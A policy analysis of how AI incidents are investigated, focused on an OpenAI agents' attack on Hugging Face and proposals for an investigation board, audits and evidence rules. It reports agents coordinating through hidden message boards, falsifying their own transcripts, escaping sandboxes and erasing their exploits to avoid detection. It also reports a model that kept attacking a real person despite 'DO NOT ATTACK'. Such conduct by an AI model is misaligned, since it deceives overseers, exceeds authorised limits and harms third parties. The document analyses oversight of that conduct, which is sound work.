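President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after Markey introduced his bill. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, and White calls them nonbinding in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

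On 3 December the White House set the first deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls (the rules and checks a company applies to its own work) are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know the standards.

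An auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work, usually on a regular schedule, while an investigator reconstructs a particular event. One advantage of audits is that they can prevent incidents. OpenAI did not run its automatic monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A competent auditor with access to the list of monitored systems might have noticed this in the spring.

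After an attack, auditors would be much less useful. OpenAI would have chosen them, and unless the new standards require otherwise, it could decide whether they investigated the incident. They could have used the deactivated prototype only with OpenAI's permission. A company that sets an inquiry's scope can also leave out important questions, as Cruise did when it left the safety of its cars out of Quinn Emanuel's inquiry.

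Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But American law regulates those auditors, and a separate body has inspected their work since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. The Accord's auditors will have no comparable oversight unless the government creates it. The FTC could bring a deception case against a developer that publicly promised an audit and then misrepresented the result, so the commitments may have some legal force, but only against companies that mislead people.

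In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the bill's four definitions of such an incident require no actual harm. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether auditors were still independent of the industry.

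The bill grew out of the pair's broader draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers could not choose that auditor, whereas under the Accord they could hire one known for leniency. Neither audit would require anyone to investigate an attack.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside laboratories

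In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would place outside evaluators inside the most advanced developers' laboratories before any incident occurs. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

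Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI might have changed the course of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and an evaluator could have asked why training was continuing. After the attack, the evaluators could have started collecting evidence on the first day, whereas the investigators OpenAI invited arrived more than a week after the company acknowledged its models' role.

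OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the prototype after the attack, so evaluators with the same access as employees could not have examined it. A law would need to give evaluators a specific right to test a model that the developer had withdrawn, and to specify who appoints them. Anthropic chose METR for its voluntary arrangement. If developers could still choose their evaluators under Amodei's law, critics could make the same complaint about them as they do about hired auditors.

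David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control. The suspicion is that a strict law might protect Anthropic's position, because a large developer can afford evaluators, risk assessments and delays more easily than a new competitor can. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call in September for a slowdown, which makes it easier to portray such proposals as a project of the leading companies.

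Sacks's objection is more persuasive against the 60-to-90-day wait and the government's power to block training than against the evaluators. A rule that applied only to the few developers with the most dangerous models would put little burden on new competitors. Evaluators could still be captured in another sense, by becoming too close to the company they work in, and the Accord's auditors face the same risk. Fixed terms and appointment by someone other than the developer would reduce it.

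The proposals would have handled the Hugging Face attack quite differently:

| Proposal | Would it have covered the attack? | Who would have chosen the outsiders? | Could they have used the deactivated prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Uncertain; most likely as a supply-chain weakness | The president, with the Senate's consent | Perhaps its files, but running it would need further powers |
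| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, as a loss of control | Incident reports would go to Homeland Security | OpenAI would have had to preserve it |
| White House Accord | Auditors would check controls, not investigate incidents | OpenAI | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators would already have been inside | Depends on the law | Only with more access than OpenAI's own researchers had |

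### The case for using existing law

On 2 December a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI-enabled attacks (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that the law already bans fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know where those laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones that might duplicate them. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, suggested that private organisations might need to take the lead on stronger safeguards.

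Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made the most developed version of this argument. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work", with more aggressive action by the FTC and more congressional oversight. He argued that incidents like the Hugging Face attack "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The law, he said, could require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they did not.

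This approach has advantages over a new board. The threat of liability affects a developer before an incident, when it is deciding whether to turn off a safeguard. Courts and existing agencies can already compel evidence and, unlike Markey's proposed board, can impose penalties. Chilson allowed that if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, the remedy might be a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks.

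A new board would also be slow. Burlison, speaking about regulation in general, doubted the value of a regulation that took two or three years to develop while the technology changed. The history of investigation boards gives him some support. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. Even the established NTSB allows itself up to two years for an investigation, and several generations of AI models could appear before a board reported on one of them.

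Opponents can also point out that OpenAI, the investigators it invited and three law enforcers are already conducting inquiries. Another investigator would want many of the same documents and interviews, and the engineers answering those requests would often be the ones repairing the safeguards.

### How supporters answer

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reported in October that existing law might not clearly answer these questions. Johnson explains that the best-known computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes a party criminally liable only if that party intended to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the 2026 incidents, nobody had asked the agent to break into a real company's systems. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has suggested amending the Act so that developers are criminally liable for their agents' hacks.

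A Senate subcommittee heard from researchers and legal scholars about the same liability problem on 30 September (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Even a perfect liability law would not replace an investigation. Chilson is right that people made the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that is a reason to investigate those decisions. To judge whether those people took reasonable care, a court would need to know who made each decision and what they knew. The public still doesn't have that information about 27 June.

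At the hearing, supporters of new legislation focused on developers' obligations. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, argued that companies could not call their models too powerful to control while leaving gaps in their own systems. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to require safety tests, incident reports, and access for independent evaluators, and to give those evaluators more legal protection. That protection would matter to an investigation, since OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators.

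The 2022 law on reporting major cyber incidents is not yet fully in operation. Until it is, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said, the government might learn of private-sector incidents only "in some soda straw way". Even a board with strong powers cannot properly investigate an incident if it hears of it months late or never.

California and the FTC need only establish whether OpenAI broke the law, not why its agents behaved as they did, which weakens the objection that a board would duplicate their work. A board could even reduce the burden by collecting the facts once and publishing them, as the NTSB does in its dockets. It would still need to agree with law enforcement agencies on who sees the evidence first, which Markey's promise of independence from enforcement does not settle.

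The objection that a board would be too slow is harder to answer. Once it existed, a board could publish early facts within about a month, as the NTSB does. But creating it would take much longer, because the president would have to nominate members, the Senate would have to confirm them, and the board would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It would probably come too late for the incidents of 2026. This delay is a good reason to impose duties to report incidents and preserve evidence first, but it doesn't justify abandoning the idea of a board.

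### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December. Markey is a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Targeted News Service, but there is no sign that either chamber has voted on his bill. The FRONTIER Act was apparently among the bills described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

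The proposals will have a more sympathetic Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Some Republicans are also interested. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans, Smalley (2026) reported on 19 November in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents.

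The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do AI research, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. They would face civil penalties for violations. Parts of the outline resemble Amodei's plan.

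President Trump could veto any of these bills, and Smalley describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so supporters would need many Republican votes. If Trump signed Markey's bill, he would nominate the board's first members.

Congress may investigate AI incidents itself before it creates another body to do so. At the December hearing, House Democrats promised to investigate AI companies once they take control in January, when their committee chairs will gain subpoena power. A committee could question OpenAI's on-call staff within months. But its members would be politicians with few technical staff, and they would have to interpret transcripts that experienced AI researchers had struggled to follow.

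## How the investigators compare, and what an AI investigation body would need

The investigators of AI incidents, cyberattacks and crashes differ mainly in who chose them, what they can demand and who decides what they publish.

| Investigator | Who starts the inquiry | Who picks the investigators | What they can compel | Who controls publication | Blame | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
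| OpenAI and Anthropic, on their own incidents | The developer | The developer | Nothing from outsiders | The developer | The developer decides | The developer |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | Nothing | OpenAI could redact | Not assigned | METR's donors, plus free model use from OpenAI |
| Quinn Emanuel at Cruise | Cruise | Cruise | Nothing | Cruise | Assigned to poor leadership and judgement | Cruise and GM |
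| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security or the president | CISA's director | Nothing | The government, but sources could withhold non-public details | No penalties, but open criticism | Homeland Security; members unpaid |
| Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board | The board, once the minister approves the terms | The minister; the board adds experts | Documents from companies involved | The board's chair | Forbidden | The government |
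| ENISA | The Commission or EU-CyCLONe, with the states' approval | ENISA | Nothing | ENISA and the states concerned | Not its task | The EU |
| NTSB | The NTSB | The NTSB | Documents, testimony and physical evidence | The NTSB | Not assigned | Congress |
| California's attorney general and the FTC | The agency | The agency | Documents, written answers and testimony | The agency or a court; confidential by default | Assigned | State or federal government |
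| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | Documents and access to the model | The Commission, with no duty to publish | Assigned, with fines | The EU |

The NTSB starts its own inquiries, compels evidence, decides what to publish and leaves blame to others. None of the other investigators does all four. The law enforcers can also compel evidence, but they collect it to prove violations, and most of it stays confidential unless a case reaches court.

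Investigators rarely have both the power to obtain evidence and the freedom to publish it. The European Commission can demand access to a model but need not tell the public what it finds. METR had no power to demand anything from OpenAI, but it published the most revealing account so far of how the agents behaved. It could do so because OpenAI cooperated, and a less willing developer might have given it very little.

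An investigator's independence depends less on who pays it than on who can end the relationship. METR takes no fees from developers, but when it reviewed four of them in the spring, it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR wrote that it offered this option, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

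No investigator in the table combines the NTSB's powers with experience reading AI agents' transcripts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that no federal law established what counted as an AI incident, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it.

### Four gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry

METR and Redwood Research could not run the main model, study the weeks before 26 June, rely on every transcript or publish everything they learned. They would have needed different powers to overcome these limits.

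OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access, which implies it still had the model and could have restored it for its own investigation. The invited investigators could only ask for access, and neither ENISA nor the Cyber Safety Review Board could have done more. Australia's board might have obtained the model's files, but could not have made OpenAI run them. The NTSB decides how anyone tests the evidence in its cases, and a body with that power over AI models could have ordered OpenAI to restart the prototype. The European Commission could also have demanded access, unless the AI Act's research exemption prevented this.

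A subpoena might have given the American enforcers files they had no means of using. California is now in a stronger position because it has sued, and its rules for civil lawsuits let a party ask to test electronic evidence as well as copy it. A judge would still have to weigh the danger of restarting the model.

A study by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates what investigators can learn from a working model. In the institute's own July incident, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer, whom it called a "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that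 the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain its conduct, a conclusion that would have been hard to establish from the original transcript alone.

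These experiments also have limits. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. The researchers also lacked the detailed information needed to determine whether Mythos 5's training explained the mismatch between its answers and its actions. An AI investigation body would need the training records as well as the model, and some models might still behave differently because they suspected a test.

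Evidence about the excluded weeks would have been easier to obtain. OpenAI described those weeks in its own report, so it had evidence about them, but METR could have studied it only if OpenAI had widened the agreement between them. None of the public bodies lets the company under investigation choose which dates the investigation covers. The American review board and ENISA would have had to rely on OpenAI's answers. Australia's board could have demanded documents, and the NTSB and American enforcers could have demanded both documents and testimony.

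OpenAI said it had erased the agents' messages from those weeks, so an investigator may be unable to obtain them even with a subpoena. However, OpenAI's responders had preserved Artifactory's storage when they took the program offline after it crashed on 4 July. That copy may not include the messages, but an investigator with legal powers could insist on searching it. Transcripts of the agents that wrote the messages may also survive.

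Legal powers would have helped least with the falsified transcripts. The transcripts never recorded the true commands, so OpenAI, METR and a prosecutor with a subpoena would all have had the same false entries. Network records held by Hugging Face, Modal and other companies could expose some of the falsehoods. The NTSB and the law enforcers could have compelled those companies to provide the records, while the other investigators would have had to ask for them.

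Some of the tampering was also hard to recognise. Wijk and colleagues' AI analysts had more expertise than a prosecutor's office would have had, but they still overlooked part of it, probably because it was complex and took place in background processes they struggled to follow.

Law enforcers could have read the redacted passages by demanding the private report, but they would normally have kept them confidential. OpenAI could have released the passages at any time. The American review board would have needed permission to publish them, and ENISA would have needed the agreement of the states concerned. The chair of Australia's board could have published them if disclosure was reasonable, and the NTSB could have done so if it needed them to support a key finding. The passages included background on how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype, so an investigator trying to explain the agents'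 behaviour would have had a good case for publishing some of them.

### Preserving the evidence

An AI investigation body with all the NTSB's powers would still depend on records that a developer made before anyone was investigating. Ezell and colleagues want governments to require developers to keep and share key incident data. But a duty that starts with the first alert would come too late to capture some evidence.

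*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory disappear first, since the next request may overwrite them. The text the model was working from at that moment is next, and is usually lost unless the software logs it. Ordinary logs and an agent's stored memory last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The longest-lasting evidence is often the best for explaining the cause, but the developer usually holds it and the victim can rarely get it. Developers would therefore have to record what agents see and do in every risky run and, after an alert, preserve the model, its settings and the relevant training records.

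OpenAI's staff had several alerts between late May and early July, so it is hard to say which counts as the first. Hugging Face also missed a warning. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes its admission that its security software had connected the first signs of the attack but "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality", so it did not call in the on-call staff. In Anthropic's case, staff found the January break-in only in August. Developers should therefore have to keep records of test runs for a minimum period, whether or not there is an alert. Seven months would barely have been enough in Anthropic's case.

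Storing transcripts is cheap. If each of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained 5 million tokens of about four characters, they would take up about 26 gigabytes. Guarding a dangerous model and protecting the personal data in the logs would cost more. Responders could also object that preserving a compromised machine delays the clean-up, and staff would hesitate to raise an alert if every alert stopped an expensive run. Automatic copying would avoid much of this problem because the run could continue during copying, though responders might sometimes have to wait for a copy before wiping a machine.

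Investigators also need to know that the evidence is genuine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which version of a model, with which settings and information, produced an action. Without such a record, if OpenAI handed over its prototype months after the attack, investigators would have to trust that it was the same model.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each record, so that anyone can detect later changes. It concedes that this would not have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face attack from communicating, but argues that it could have made their captured records harder to rewrite. However, the agents faked the output before the transcript recorded it, so the fingerprint would have matched the false entry. The recording software therefore has to run somewhere the agent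 cannot reach.

### Which incidents to investigate

An AI investigation body could not open a case every time an agent broke a rule. METR documented 44 incidents from companies' publications, companies' private reports and its own tests (*Progress Report*, 2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one agent that designed an exploit to erase itself after running so that it would avoid detection.

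The companies' own numbers are far larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, including escapes from test environments and website hijackings. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Large totals are unsurprising when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. In one set of adversarial experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

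The NTSB handles about three cases a year for each employee. At that rate, investigating 20,000 AI incidents a year would take more than 6,000 staff. Some AI incidents may also take more work per case, since the Hugging Face attack was far harder to reconstruct than a typical light-aircraft accident.

Legal thresholds tend to have the opposite problem and exclude serious cases. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and then applied it to the models inside them. Only one of the four kinds of harm in the definition, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers fit the attack better, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events "outside of red-teaming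 or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report the attack.

California and the EU also make such exceptions for testing. The exceptions are understandable because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins all began in tests.

A better threshold would be whether an agent affected people or systems outside the test without consent. The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's break-ins would qualify, but the many escapes that harmed nobody outside would not. The false police tip would also qualify, so the body would need discretion to record minor cases without investigating them. A second trigger could cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, disable monitoring or falsify records, unless they had been told to for the test. Developers could reasonably complain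 that this exception is vague, since OpenAI had told its agents to hack something and it might be unclear whether the exception covered what they did.

The body would also have to decide whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. If a developer could report a pattern of failures as many small events, none might reach the threshold.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want investigations to open "only upon clear triggers" and to stay limited to the incident, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. This would protect developers from open-ended searches of their files. METR's July standard was broader and also covered whether an incident was part of a pattern. The Hugging Face case supports METR's approach, because an investigator confined to the attack in July might never have learned about the message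 boards in May. Triggers should limit which cases the body opens, but once a case is open, the body should be able to trace its causes as far back as they go.

An investigation body could not rely on developers' own reports alone to find these cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Victims and employees should therefore be able to report directly to the body. Public databases cannot fill this role because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, they rely mainly on news reports and have no investigators.

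### Access that protects secrets

The UK institute and Anthropic found a workable compromise for the Mythos 5 study. A few researchers at each organisation could analyse the complete transcripts, and a larger group could see redacted versions. The institute is also giving METR the transcripts and relevant access for an independent review. An investigation body could use the same two tiers of access, with legal penalties for leaks.

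If a developer can read investigators' test prompts, it learns what they suspect and can prepare its explanation. A pilot at Google DeepMind showed one way to prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such methods would be particularly useful in a hostile investigation, although they cannot show whether the developer has supplied the right model.

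Security is the most serious objection to outside access. Every new copy of a dangerous model gives thieves another target, and METR's security problems this year make the concern hard to dismiss. Investigators could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, as METR did at OpenAI. They would then need their own technicians to check the equipment, because the company under investigation would control it.

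An AI investigation body would need rules on what the public may read, as well as protection against theft of evidence. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for certain confidential information. If the developer decided what qualified, it would have the same right to redact that OpenAI had. The NTSB's approach is better because the company can object but the agency decides. The drawback is that a competitor might learn something valuable about how the developer trains its models.

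### Early findings and protected testimony

An AI investigation body should publish basic facts within about a month, as the NTSB does, because other developers may be running similar tests. The first report should avoid explaining why the agents acted as they did. After two days at OpenAI, METR's investigators still misunderstood the attack, and Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of Claude's conduct in September. Dates, affected systems and failed safeguards are easier to establish and more useful in an emergency.

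An AI investigation body would sometimes have to leave details out of its first report, because describing a software flaw before anyone had repaired it would help other attackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used previously unknown flaws. The body would have to warn the software's makers and users privately before publishing a description of such flaws.

Later findings depend more on witnesses. A federal law protecting their testimony would have to bind state courts as well, or California could still use the testimony in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The law would also have to protect witnesses from retaliation by their employers.

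Victims might object that a company could keep damaging facts out of court by giving them to the safety investigator. The law can largely prevent this by protecting only what witnesses say and leaving existing documents, such as logs and messages, available to law enforcers. Australia also protects documents, which would go too far for AI because documents and logs are often the only evidence of what a developer knew.

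### Whether investigators should also give orders

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether investigators should have regulatory powers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that could demand any information it needed to find the cause of an incident, then order the developer to improve its security. The proposal draws on incident rules in other security-critical industries, though it notes that the NTSB cannot order companies to make changes.

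*Beyond Training* (2026) takes the opposite view and supports Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should create independent investigators and separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. It warns that when companies, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

The case for letting one agency both investigate incidents and issue orders is strongest in the United States, which has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA. But an agency that had ordered a safeguard would have to judge its own decision if the safeguard later failed, and developers would treat its engineers as potential adversaries from the first interview. It would be better to give another agency the power to issue orders and require it to answer each of the investigators' recommendations by a deadline. Until Congress created such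 an agency, developers could be required to answer the recommendations publicly.

Separation also creates a timing problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority so that developers do not face several investigations at once, but a state attorney general might then have to wait while evidence went stale and witnesses forgot. The law could give the safety investigators first access to the model and the logs for a limited period, and require them to copy everything before testing it. Enforcers could then start their own work without waiting for the final report.

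### Money and staff

METR's free model use during its six days at OpenAI was worth about $400,000. Ten inquiries of that size would need about $4 million for computing, before salaries, travel or secure offices. METR (2026) announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months for all its work. That makes it easier for METR to refuse a developer's money, but donors can change their minds, and an official body should not have to ask them for its budget.

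Congress could fund the body directly, as it does the NTSB, but could then cut its budget after an unwelcome report. A levy on the largest developers would be steadier if the law fixed the amount and the companies could not withhold it. Critics would still suspect that the body was reluctant to damage an industry that funded it. Even so, a levy set several years in advance seems less risky than direct funding, since neither a developer nor Congress could easily punish the body for one investigation.

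More funding would not immediately produce investigators. In July, a White House official said the federal team that tests advanced models could "certainly benefit" from more resources, but that hiring was difficult (Whitford, 2026, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*).

Competition for these specialists is likely to grow. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this would apply to roughly five companies. Auditors could probably offer higher pay and more predictable work than a government body.

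Many of the people who best understand the models have worked at the leading developers. They may own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return. The body could require recruits to sell their shares and stay out of cases involving a recent employer, but stricter rules would reduce the number of applicants. There are so few leading developers that a recruit free to investigate one would often have worked for a rival, and the developer under investigation could make the same complaint Microsoft made about the Cyber Safety Review Board.

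METR has hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, so some people with the necessary skills have never worked for a developer. The body could put such researchers in charge of its investigations and use former developer staff as advisers, who would explain how a system worked but not help decide what had gone wrong. The advisers' knowledge would soon be out of date, however, so the investigators would have to rely on the developer's current engineers to explain recent changes, much as the NTSB relies on a manufacturer's engineers.
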